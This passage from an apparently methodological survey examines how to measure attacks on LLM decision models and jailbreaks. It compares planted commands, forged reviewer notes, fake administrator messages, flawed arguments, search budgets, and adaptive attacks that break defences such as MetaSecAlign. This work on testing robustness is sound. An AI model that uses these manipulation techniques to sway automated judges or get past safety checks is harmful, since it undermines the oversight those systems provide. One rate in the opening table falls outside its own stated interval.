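| Command inside an answer option | 21.1% | 13.4–64.3% | 97% |
| Reordered answer options | 2.4% | 0.0–4.9% | 100% |
| Reordered evidence | 72.0% | 5.9–50.0% | 100% |
| Near-miss answer options | 8.3% | 17.3–83.9% | 19% |

Rewording the evidence or reordering the options rarely changed any of the nine models' decisions. Misspellings worked best against Jev, but successful searches needed a median of 578 calls, compared with 24 for a flawed argument. Reordering the evidence also appears to work well against Jev, but the estimate is imprecise, with only 25 suitable questions and an uncertainty interval from 33% to 100%.

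Commands flipped Jev's decisions more often than flawed arguments did, by 15 points. On six of the eight open models, flawed arguments flipped more decisions than the most effective kind of command. The open models may be more vulnerable to arguments, or the search may just have fitted the commands more closely to Jev. Either way, the finding that commands are the strongest type on Jev doesn't carry over to other models. Hidden commands don't explain why the arguments work. A keyword filter found command-like phrases in 17 of the 536 arguments that counted toward Jev's rate, and the rest flipped 77.6% of decisions.

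Near-miss options are wrong answers that differ from the correct one in a single detail. They flipped only 8.3% of Jev's decisions, but 83.9% and 60.6% of the decisions made by two open models that measure how similar a text is to each answer. The same two models were the least affected by commands. A likely explanation, which *JevAdvBench* also offers, is that a model that compares texts doesn't follow instructions but struggles to tell two nearly identical options apart.

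The review matters most for the methods where it discarded the largest share of items. It discarded 57% of the irrelevant backgrounds, often because they had added facts that were relevant to the question. It also discarded 81% of the near-miss options, whose success rate on Jev would have been 38.4% without the review.

The reviewing models are not very reliable. In a check against another language model's labels for about 50 texts, the first stage agreed with the labels 75% of the time (kappa of only 0.14) and the stricter second stage 74% (kappa of only 0.41).

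On the pessimistic assumption that every discarded text was a failed attack, Jev's overall failure rate would fall from 46.3% to 32.3%. A rough equivalent for each method is its success rate multiplied by the share of its texts that passed. This lowers the fake administrator to about 77%, the override command to 64%, the flawed argument to 54%, the third party's opinion to 39% and irrelevant background to 29%. The two commands swap ranks and irrelevant background falls below the third party's opinion, but all five methods remain well above synonyms and rephrased sentences.

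"Authority" means something different in each of these studies. Zhou and colleagues use it for a false medical claim attributed to an official source, Birur and colleagues for a claimed earlier decision followed by a command, and *JevAdvBench* for a command falsely presented as coming from an administrator. The three success rates, 69.5% on average over the medical configurations, 68.2% on gpt-6-luna and 86.1% on Jev, therefore don't measure the same effect.

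### Why planted commands work in some tests and not in others

The results for commands seem to contradict each other most directly on Jev. On a task about the content of emails, *FlipJev* tried standard planted commands, ranging from a simple request for the wrong answer to a forged copy of Jev's own output. In 10,240 paired tests, none changed a correct decision. Five of these strategies also changed nothing on 11 other collections of text. Birur and colleagues cite success rates of 1.8% to 3.5% from an earlier study that planted text in the tool results of agents, and their own bare command succeeded about as rarely. Yet in *JevAdvBench*, commands flipped 92.0% and 86.1% of the decisions of JEV 1.13, one of the two versions that Birur and colleagues tested.

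Search explains part of the difference, because the commands that failed were fixed in advance, while *JevAdvBench* kept rewriting its commands in response to Jev's answers. Search can't explain all of it, because the first version of each *JevAdvBench* command succeeded about a quarter of the time before any search. A language model had written that version for the particular question, and tailoring alone may make a command much more effective than a stock phrase.

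The successful commands can also include misleading claims and fake updates to the grading criteria, which the instructions for writing them allow. In the published example, the override command is worded as a clarification of the task, with a claim that the criteria for a complete answer have changed. Under the classification above, this is a corrupted rule with a command attached. The 92.0% is therefore compatible with the finding that Jev almost always ignores bare orders.

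Success rates also depend on which items are attacked. *FlipJev* attacked only correct decisions that Jev was confident in, which are harder to change. When Birur and colleagues divided their item-target pairs into quarters by how far ahead Jev's original answer was, their searched attack succeeded on 62% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest lead and 21% in the quarter with the largest. The choice of items could explain some of the gap between 0% and 2%, but not a gap of 90 points.

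Other kinds of text can flip confident decisions. *FlipJev* also searched for short endings that work on many documents, and found one for each of nine collections. Across the nine collections, these endings flipped the decisions on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note flipped none.

Most of the endings are garbled questions about whether the negative answer is accurate. None contains a fact about the document, an argument or a command. Removing or rearranging their words cut the success rate to 4% or less, so they seem to be triggers that depend on exact wording. They fit none of the seven types well. An instruction to treat the document as untrusted didn't weaken the five endings that kept the full form of a question about the answer's accuracy.

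The most effective ending for a different task, judging whether an agent had acted safely, does fit a type. It is a reviewer's note saying the actions had already been checked and found safe. It flipped 9 of 30 unsafe cases in one collection, which supports Birur and colleagues' finding that claimed decisions can change Jev's answers when commands don't. But the ending found for a second collection of agent records flipped only 1 of 30, so the effect varies even within one task.

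Some models follow bare commands. Birur and colleagues report that a single plain instruction usually changed GLiNER2.5's answers, and that decider-4b responded most to an order to be confident combined with a statement of the wrong answer. A test using only bare commands would rate Jev and gpt-6-luna as nearly immune and GLiNER2.5 as weak, even though gpt-6-luna follows a forged review note about two thirds of the time.

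### Which types hold up across studies

Confident false claims that give or imply a reason for the wrong answer cause errors most reliably. Unsourced and official claims each changed at least 41% of correct answers in every configuration of the medical study, and flawed arguments flipped more than half of the decisions of Jev and all eight open models. There is less evidence that claimed earlier decisions cause errors reliably. The fixed review note was very effective on gpt-6-luna, but it failed on JEV 1.13 more than 80% of the time.

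Synonyms, rephrased sentences and reordered options consistently cause few errors in *JevAdvBench*. Lan and colleagues found a higher failure rate for edits to the evidence, 36.6% on Jev after their check, but they had built those edits against Jev. None of the other five models failed on more than 22.5% of them. Edits to the evidence probably cause many errors only when they are found by searching against the particular model.

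The evidence on other people's opinions is mixed. Patient claims succeeded on 18.5% of medical questions, while third-party opinions flipped 57.5% of Jev's decisions. The third-party opinions benefited from a search, and a patient's view of a diagnosis may also influence a model less than a colleague's view of a support ticket. The models differ too. Within the medical study alone, the success rate for patient claims ranged from 6.0% for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort to 43.3% for Qwen3.6-27B.

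Irrelevant detail shows a similar split, with 20.9% for spurious anchors in medicine and 67.4% for irrelevant background on Jev. The background texts can hint at a wrong answer, because the search favours those that push Jev toward a chosen one. In one example, the question is what a complete reply to a customer's question about virtual cards must provide. The added anecdote about a friend at a bank mentions account balances, and "account balance" is one of the wrong options. A study should test suggestive background separately from details that have no connection to any answer, since a single rate for both would be a poor measure of either.

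How many errors planted commands and near-miss options cause depends on the system, and the effect of commands also depends heavily on what else the text contains. A fair set of manipulations therefore needs several wordings of each type, with claims and commands tested both separately and together. Each claim attributed to an official source should also be tested without the source, to show whether the authority or the statement itself changed the decision. The set also needs a neutral text of about the same length, attached to the same items, to show how often a decision changes just because the input is longer.

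## Giving every attack the same strength

One attack type can have a higher success rate than another just because its attacker had more chances. Five things determine how strong an attack is:

- the number of tries, or query budget, which is how many times the attacker may call the model for one item;
- feedback, which can be nothing at all, the model's answer, or a probability for every answer;
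- tailoring, meaning whether the attacker writes new text for each item or sends the same text to all of them;
- permitted edits, such as whether the attacker may invent facts or change the answer menu;
- the skill of the attack's author, who may be a person or a language model, and the effort spent on tuning the attack.

### How repeated tries raise the success rate

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

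1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attack with a 1% chance per try and 392 tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

In the invented table, attack A succeeded on 57% of items and attack B on 11%. Suppose those are the rates for a single try. With ten tries, attack B's success rate would rise to 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%, passing 57% on the eighth try. A study that gave attack B ten tries and attack A one would rank B first, although A would reach more than 99.9% with ten tries.

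The formula assumes that one success is enough, that all items are equally hard, and that the tries are independent. Tries aren't independent when a search uses the model's answers to choose its next text, because later texts are usually better than the first. They also aren't independent when a failed text is resent to a consistent model, because it will usually fail again. Jev, for example, gave a wrong answer on only 4 of 2,388 repeated calls with unaltered items in *JevAdvBench*.

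Items are rarely equally hard, and the differences strongly affect the result. The next table shows three invented attacks that each succeed on 11% of items in a single try.

| Chance of success per try | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 11% on every item | 11% | 69% |
| 65% on a tenth of the items, 5% on the rest | 11% | 46% |
| 100% on 11% of the items, 0% on the rest | 11% | 11% |

Applying the formula to an average success rate therefore overstates what more tries will achieve. Unequal difficulty can also change which of two attacks ranks higher, even when both get the same number of tries. If attack A always works on 57% of items and never on the others, extra tries don't raise its success rate. Attack B, with an 11% chance of working on each try for every item, overtakes it when both get eight tries.

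*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this among jailbreaks of GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes random surface changes to a request had a lower success rate than an attack called ADV-LLM after one try, but a higher one after 15 tries.

To predict such curves, they assume that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. After a large number of tries *N*, the success rate is then approximately

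1 − *C* / *N*^*α*,

where *C* is a constant that depends on *α* and *β*. A small *α* means that many requests are nearly immune. Suppose *α* is 0.4 and an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries. Ten times as many tries would leave about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken, for a success rate of 84%. If all requests were equally hard, the rate would be practically 100%.

Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The fitted values hold only for one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so changing any of these requires fitting them again.

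*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows when attack success grows slowly with repeated tries. The share of unbroken requests shrinks slowly, as a power of the number of tries, if some requests are almost perfectly safe, but exponentially if even the safest request has some minimum chance of breaking. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed the exponential pattern under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. Under this attack, even the safest requests produced an unsafe response about 10% of the time, so 50 tries would leave less than 1% of them unbroken. A stronger commercial model stayed close to the slower pattern under attack. The gap between two models after one try therefore doesn't reliably predict the gap after 50.

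### The comparison of 392 tries with one

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG on 31%. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Its designers drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to choose which one to judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps to optimize the string it adds to a request, then drew a single response.

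Any request with at least a 1% chance of a harmful response per sample would almost certainly yield at least one across 392 samples. The 58-point gap is therefore weak evidence that generation exploitation is the better method, though it isn't evidence for GCG either. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would judge GCG on 392 of the 500 strings it built during its run.

They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. They sent the same 100 requests to two Llama 2 models and drew 49 responses to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with randomness, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. The chance fell for many other requests, so the average barely changed. Most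 of the method's apparent strength came from combining random settings with many tries.

### Search budgets in the studies of decision models

*JevAdvBench* gave its 12 methods between 64 and 1,024 calls to Jev per question. The table shows how many calls a successful search typically used.

| Calls allowed | Method | Median calls per successful search |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Rephrased sentence | 18 |
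| 64 | Near-miss answer options | 8 |
| 96 | Irrelevant background, third party's opinion, flawed argument, both commands in the evidence | 24 each |
| 96 | Command inside an answer option | 20 |
| 128 | Reordered answer options | 24 |
| 128 | Reordered evidence | 107 |
| 256 | Synonyms | 109 |
| 1,024 | Misspelled characters | 578 |

These budgets don't explain why commands and arguments did better than rewording. Synonyms and misspellings had the largest budgets and still flipped fewer decisions. Misspellings alone used 633,022 of about a million calls. Half of the successful searches for misspellings took 578 calls or more, so a cap of 96 would probably have cut their 24.1% success rate by more than half. The same model wrote the commands, arguments, opinions and background texts, with the same budget for each, so the number of calls can't explain the differences among them either.

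The review for changes to the correct answer came after the search, and the researchers didn't search again when a text was rejected. A method that often changes the correct answer therefore wastes many of its tries on texts that don't count. Misspellings flipped 41.2% of decisions before the review and 24.1% after it, while synonyms flipped 27.5% before and 9.1% after.

*JevAdvBench* also measured what searching adds, using 465 combinations of question and method. The writing model's first text flipped 13.1% of decisions, searches that stopped within 24 calls flipped 29.0%, and the full search flipped 43.2%. Rewording gained the most from searching, since its first proposals flipped only 0.8% of decisions. A study with one try per item would therefore underrate rewording more than commands, which worked about a quarter of the time on the first try.

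Birur and colleagues compared fixed attack text with text found by search on seven models, using the same items and target answers for both. The search could use up to 256 calls but never reached that limit. It succeeded 3.0 to 8.0 times as often as the nine one-call templates did on average (three texts, each plain and in two encodings).

The models ranked in the same order under both tests, except for one pair. The model clef failed more often than decider-4b under the templates (16.1% against 9.9%) but less often under the search (69.1% against 78.9%). A buyer choosing between these two by failure rate would pick a different model depending on the test.

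The ratios of 3.0 to 8.0 overstate the advantage of searching over a well-chosen template, because the template average includes six encoded versions that mostly work badly. On gpt-6-luna, the search succeeded on 88.2% of decisions, 4.2 times the template average of 20.9% but only 1.3 times the 68.2% that the plain review note reached with a single call.

Birur and colleagues acknowledge that their search differs from the templates in three ways: it tailors the text, makes more calls and uses the model's probabilities as feedback. They offer some indirect evidence about the effect of feedback. When the model started out nearly certain and gave the target answer a probability below 0.01, the search had little feedback to guide it at first. On JEV 1.13, it succeeded in 26% of those cases and 62% of the others. On the small model strands-2B, the rates were 11% and 60%. On gpt-6-luna, the starting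 probability made no difference.

Missing feedback may explain these gaps, but near-certain decisions may also be harder to change. A second search that uses only the model's answers and the same number of calls would separate the two explanations, but Birur and colleagues didn't run one.

Comparing searches from different papers is harder still. Birur and colleagues report that JevOut succeeded on 61% to 73% of decisions in its own study with at most 64 calls, while their search, with four times that limit, succeeded on 31.6% and 36.6% for the two versions of Jev. JevOut targets only the wrong answer to which the model gives the highest probability, while their search targets every wrong answer in turn, including very implausible ones. JevOut's text must also sound natural and can't name the target answer, restrictions that the other search doesn't have. The success rates therefore can't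 show which search is better.

### Tuning and the choice of settings

Most attacks have settings, and the choice of settings can matter as much as the number of tries. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two jailbreaks at many settings on 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites the request after seeing each response. The researchers tested nine settings of PAIR, varying the attacking model's instructions and the number of rounds. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the tested model a letter code through examples, then sends the request in that code. The researchers tested 36 settings of this attack, varying the code and the number of examples.

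| Attack and tested model | Mean over settings | Best single setting | At least one setting succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

All settings together succeed on 18 to 33 percentage points more requests than the best single setting. Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings succeed on different requests. They may be right, but they didn't control for the extra tries that come with more settings. With one round on Mistral-7B, PAIR's three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If all requests were equally hard, three independent tries at those rates would succeed on 49% of them (1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76), and the observed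 figure was 48%. Running the best set three times might have worked as well as running each set once.

The gap between the mean and the best setting matters more when comparing attack types. Maple and colleagues note that new jailbreak papers often compare their method with a single setting of an older one. If researchers tune their own attack but run the older one at a typical setting, two equally good attacks can appear very different in strength. On Mistral-7B, bijection learning would look about five times weaker untuned than tuned.

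Tuning can also change the kind of attack being tested. The encoding attack's headline rate, 81% on Mistral-7B, comes from a setting whose "code" leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the model receives the request in plain text. No setting with any other tested code exceeded 28%.

### Adaptive and transferred attacks

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the tested model behaves. An attacker who transfers an attack prepares it on one model and replays it unchanged on another. The distinction matters whenever researchers build one set of attacks and run it on many models, which takes much less compute than searching for attacks on each one.

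*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) precisely defines the attackers that web-browsing programs may face. A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses one fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack. An adaptive attacker refines these pages using the defence's explanations or the program's responses and actions. In the transfer setting, the attacker reuses pages optimised against another program and never calls the target.

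Transferred attacks usually understate how vulnerable the new model is. Birur and colleagues took attack texts found for gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's *Decisions* interface and replayed them through the ordinary chat interface. The replays succeeded 28.0% of the time, while a new search against the chat interface succeeded on 76.5% of decisions. Both interfaces report the same model name, so even a change of interface can considerably weaken a transferred attack. Part of the drop may occur simply because the texts refer to answers by names that the chat interface never displays.

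*JevAdvBench* built its texts against one model, Jev, so it calls its rates on the eight open models lower bounds. The texts flipped 46.3% of decisions on Jev and between 34.0% and 51.7% on the open models. The two open models above 50% are probably more vulnerable than Jev on the items tested, but the six below 46.3% aren't necessarily more robust, since searches against them might have raised their rates above Jev's.

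A fixed set of attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is if its developers trained it on those attacks or similar ones. The model may learn to recognise familiar phrases without learning to ignore irrelevant claims. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that training on attack examples remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. Several defences with low attack success rates on a fixed set, including MetaSecAlign, had rates of up to 50.0% once the attacker could revise the planted commands.

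*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a larger gap for the same defence. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a fixed set of tests for agents, and a search-based attack raised it to 96% in the same setting. Part of that increase would probably occur even on a model that had never seen the fixed attacks, because a search makes more attempts. Researchers could test for memorisation by writing new attacks of the same type and trying each old and new attack once. If the model resists only the old ones, it has probably learned to recognise them.

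The different results for MetaSecAlign also show that attacks described as "adaptive" can vary in strength. The two studies used different attacks, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often than either study reported.

### What each remedy leaves unequal

An equal query budget for every attack removes the error of comparing 392 tries with one, but the same number of calls can provide different amounts of information. Jev and gpt-6-luna return probabilities to two decimal places, while the other models that Birur and colleagues tested return four, so a search can detect smaller signs of progress on the others. The chat interface returned no probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from nine calls each time. Some attacks also can't use a large budget. An attack that reorders three answer options, for example, has only six possible orders to try, far fewer than a limit of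 128 calls allows.

Plotting success against the number of tries is better than comparing attacks at a single equal budget, because the curve shows whether one attack leads throughout or the order changes. This takes little extra work if the researchers record the call on which each search succeeded. The early part of the curve can still mislead, since a search designed for 96 calls may explore at first and would use its calls differently if it had only ten. The curve also reflects any differences between the attacks in feedback, tuning or permitted edits.

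A repeated-sampling baseline shows how much of an attack's success comes from the number of tries alone. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unaltered requests, using a very random setting, and 83% of the requests had at least one response that counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but if an attack can't clearly beat plain repetition, there is little evidence that it adds anything. For a decision model as consistent as Jev, this baseline will be close to zero, and making random changes to the text gives a more demanding one, though neither baseline makes different attacks equally strong.

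Judge errors also add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, independently each time, 50 failed tries will produce at least one false success 92% of the time. Scoring the selected text again reduces this problem. *JevAdvBench* sends each final text three more times and requires at least two wrong answers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered jailbreak success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The ranking of the attacks didn't change, but the test used only ten requests.

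Equal tuning effort is the hardest remedy to define. Researchers can try the same number of settings for each attack, choose the best on one set of items and report its success rate on another. But an attack with three settings and one with 36 don't offer the same room for improvement, and an attack that other people have refined for years has an advantage that no rule about settings can remove. Having one language model write the texts for every attack type, as *JevAdvBench* mostly does, reduces differences in skill, but that model may still be better at writing arguments than at choosing misspellings.

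None of these remedies equalises the edits each attack is permitted. Making them fully equal would erase the distinction between attack types, which are defined by what the attacker may change. An attacker who may only swap synonyms, for example, can't add a false rule, however many attempts are allowed. Researchers can still hold constant every feature of the edits that doesn't define the type, such as the length of the added text, the field it goes in and whether it may name the target answer.

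## Comparing models

Under equally strong attacks, models can differ in how often they fail and in which attacks make them fail. How often a model fails matters most when choosing one, but building a defence requires knowing which attacks cause the failures. Each "model" in a results table is one version from one training run, used through one interface with particular settings, and changing any of these can change both how often it fails and which attacks succeed.

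### How often models fail under the same attack

Birur and colleagues searched for attacks against each of their seven decision models separately, so their targeted success rates don't depend on how well an attack transfers between models. The rates range from 31.6% for JEV 1.14 to 99.4% for GLiNER2.5, which is by far the least accurate model. The highest rate among the other six is still 88.2%.

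Accuracy before the attack doesn't explain the differences among those six models. In two pairs, the models differed by only one correct answer before the attack but by about 20 points in attack success rate.

| Model | Correct before attack | Targeted success rate | Items where every wrong answer could be forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| strands-2B | 217 of 240 | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| decider-4b | 218 of 240 | 78.9% | 58.5% |
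| clef | 229 of 240 | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 228 of 240 | 88.2% | 77.2% |

By a rough calculation, each gap is about five times its standard error even if each item counts as a single observation, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain it. The order of the models depends partly on the measure. The attacker reached a chosen answer 12 points less often on strands-2B than on clef, but could force every wrong answer on slightly more of the strands-2B items.

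*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report by Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, found an even wider spread among general-purpose models. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. Success rates ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Averaged across the models, success rates for the five families of conversational strategy varied much less, from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role play. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

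In this comparison, the model mattered far more than the strategy. Even without the two most extreme models, the other 13 span 36 points, more than three times the gap between strategies. But this result may depend on which strategies were compared. All five use persuasion over several turns, and none is as weak as reordering answer options. On Jev alone, the 12 methods in *JevAdvBench* had success rates from 2.4% to 92.0%.

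Cisco's figures also warrant some caution because the report takes its success labels from Cisco's own earlier evaluation and gives no error rates for the judge. The error margins are probably too narrow because they treat all the counted attacks as independent, although each conversation supplied about five of them.

The ranking changed when Conley and Chang used single prompts instead of conversations. Nova 2 Lite, the most resistant model in conversation, failed on about 34% of single prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of conversational attacks, while Gemini 3 Pro failed on 18.1% and 73.4%. The two tests used different prompts, so the extra turns may not account for all of the change, but a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

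### Which attacks each model fails on

Lan and colleagues compared six decision models under two kinds of manipulation. In the first, they edited the evidence, and they counted an edit only if the edited item passed their check. In the second, they added a short text promoting a wrong answer, using one of four templates: a direct command, an instruction to check the answer against the attacker's choice, a note, or the wrong answer repeated several times. The table gives the share of items on which at least one version changed the model's answer.

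| Model | Edits to the evidence | Any added text | Most effective added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 36.6% | 46.3% | Self-check, 31.6% |
| KEV | 20.0% | 19.0% | Repetition, 14.0% |
| AutoTrust | 12.5% | 57.2% | Direct command, 39.0% |
| OpenJEV | 12.8% | 67.2% | Self-check, 51.1% |
| Bosun | 22.5% | 45.9% | Repetition, 37.3% |
| Liquid D1 | 19.5% | 16.5% | Repetition, 10.9% |

AutoTrust and OpenJEV failed least often under edits and most often under added text. Failure rates can't be compared between the two columns, because the edits had more versions per item, and the edits favour the other models over Jev, their original target. But the five models other than Jev received identical inputs within each column, so their ranks can be compared. KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1 stay in the same order in both columns, so the ranking changes only because AutoTrust and OpenJEV move. In a wider test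 of 30 models on a smaller, selected set of attacks, GLiNER2.5 had the lowest failure rate under edits (11.4%), but added text still made it give the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time.

Even successive versions of one product fail on somewhat different items. JEV 1.13 and 1.14 both answered correctly on 981 of Birur and colleagues' item-target pairs. Of these, the search succeeded on both versions for 251 pairs, only on the older version for 107, only on the newer one for 57, and on neither for 566. The upgrade therefore reduced the failure rate but also introduced new failures, many of them in assigning companies to industries. Some of these differences may be due to chance in the search, and repeating the search on the same version would measure how many.

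Different models' failures overlap more than expected by chance. All seven models initially gave the correct answer on 641 pairs, and the search succeeded against every model on 72 of them. If the models failed independently at their overall rates, the expected number would be about 20. Some pairs are probably easier to attack regardless of the model.

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to map such shared weaknesses for jailbreaks. They placed each prompt on a grid of 625 cells according to how indirectly it makes its request and how much authority it claims. They then searched each cell for the prompt that produced the most harmful response, scored from 0 to 1. After 15,000 search steps per model, the score exceeded 0.5 in 370 of the 394 cells filled for Llama-3-8B, in 146 of 227 for GPT-OSS-20B and in none for GPT-5-Mini.

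GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50, possibly because of the scoring rule. The listed settings appear to give half the weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes. If so, a response that neither judge marks as unsafe can't score above 0.50.

Munshi and colleagues also searched five other models, with a smaller budget of 3,000 queries each, and measured the overlap between models with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of cells filled for both models by the number filled for either. The index ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, compared with about 0.13 for cells filled at random. But it appears to count every filled cell, including those with harmless responses, so part of the overlap may reflect only which cells the search tends to fill. The overlap between two searches against the same model would be a useful baseline.

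The paper's count of shared weaknesses also contains an error. It lists 64 cells that the search exploited on one of the five models, 43 on two, 28 on three, 30 on four and 28 on all five, for a total of 193. Adding the 296 cells listed as never exploited gives 489, not the expected 625. The models may well share weak regions, but the size of the overlap can't be determined from these numbers.

### What one checkpoint can show

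Most comparisons test only one checkpoint (saved copy) of each model, so they can't show whether a model retrained on the same data would fail on the same attacks. The study by Chang and colleagues can show this for small models, because its 150 models include three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes (collections of training text, each with its own filtering and mixing).

With only 20 responses to each prompt, even two identical models would have slightly different vulnerability profiles, so Chang and colleagues corrected each correlation for this noise:

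corrected correlation = *r* / √(*ρ*₁ × *ρ*₂),

where *r* is the observed correlation and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. They estimated reliability by comparing the profile from half of a model's responses with the profile from the other half. If both profiles have a reliability of 0.9, for example, an observed correlation of 0.9 becomes 1.

The table compares two models that share a pretraining run, share only their data, or share neither.

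| Measure | Same run | New run, same data | New run, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that works on one model at least 90% of the time also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two jailbreak templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

On all three measures, most of the change appears between runs. Of 91 templates, the same one was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of comparisons across runs, compared with 0.05% within a run.

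Pretraining runs can produce models with different weaknesses even when they share a random seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from its original seed, on different hardware and software. The three runs correlated at only 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for a shared run. Sharing only the starting values, or only the order of the training text, made no detectable difference. Tiny variations in how the hardware carries out the calculations seem to be enough to cause the differences.

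The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models fail (interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%), and the order of the safety-training examples for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are so wide that even the ranking of the three factors is uncertain.

These percentages are also shares of a fairly small total. The average failure rates of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, close to the 3.4-point error from judging a recipe by a single model, so comparing two recipes with one model each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe cut the error to 2.0 points.

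A claim based on one checkpoint is therefore safer if it concerns a large difference. By these figures, two models trained on the same data would typically differ by about 5 points in their overall failure rate. If decision models vary as little, the 20-point gaps that Birur and colleagues found are unlikely to result from chance differences between training runs. A claim that one jailbreak template works slightly better than another needs evidence from several training runs, or should apply only to the checkpoint tested. Some findings about individual prompts carry over between runs. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run.

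These results may not hold for the models companies use. The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, because testing larger ones would require several expensive training runs on identical data. Models with 150 million and 300 million parameters showed the same pattern. All the models come from one family of training runs and were trained with nearly identical recipes, although replacing the safety data in one recipe barely changed the result.

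The study also measured refusal of harmful requests rather than wrong decisions, and its automated judge missed many refusals. Correcting the judge's results with human labels lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. On four models whose responses the researchers labelled themselves, models from the same run still had more similar profiles, by 0.156 in uncorrected correlation (interval 0.036 to 0.294), so the judge's errors don't explain the whole effect.

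### The configuration is part of the model

Birur and colleagues attacked gpt-6-luna through two interfaces and, in ordinary chat, at three levels of reasoning effort. They searched for new attack texts in every setting.

| Interface and reasoning effort | Targeted success rate | Items where every wrong answer could be forced |
|---|---|---|
| *Decisions* interface | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| Chat, none | 76.5% | 45.2% |
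| Chat, low | 61.3% | 36.0% |
| Chat, high | 59.9% | 33.1% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 28 points, more than the gap between strands-2B and decider-4b. If gpt-6-luna were compared with the other six models using its result through chat at high reasoning effort, it would rank close to strands-2B instead of second to last.

The effect of the interface alone is unclear because several things changed together. Chat lacked the answer names and probabilities, the *Decisions* interface probably adds its own hidden instructions, and the researchers took a majority vote over nine responses each time in chat. The search also had coarser feedback in chat, so part of the 12-point drop may reflect a weaker attack rather than a more resistant model. The only evidence that both interfaces use the same underlying model is the shared model name.

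The comparison within chat is cleaner because the researchers changed only reasoning effort. Nearly all of the drop came with low effort, and raising effort to high changed little.

Cisco's comparison counts Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and with reasoning on as two of its 15 models. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, and of single-prompt attacks from 34.2% to 24.0%.

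System prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) reports jailbreak success rates from 22% to 80% for the small model Gemma 3 4B, depending on which of 100 system prompts it was given. A result for Gemma 3 4B that doesn't specify the system prompt would therefore be a poor guide to how a particular deployment behaves.

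### Whether accuracy, size or reasoning predicts resistance

Across the seven models Birur and colleagues tested, more accurate models tended to fail less often under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and resistance. But this correlation depends on the two versions of Jev at one end of the range and GLiNER2.5 at the other. Among the four models in between, the correlation is −0.4. Seven models are too few to establish whether more accurate models are generally more resistant.

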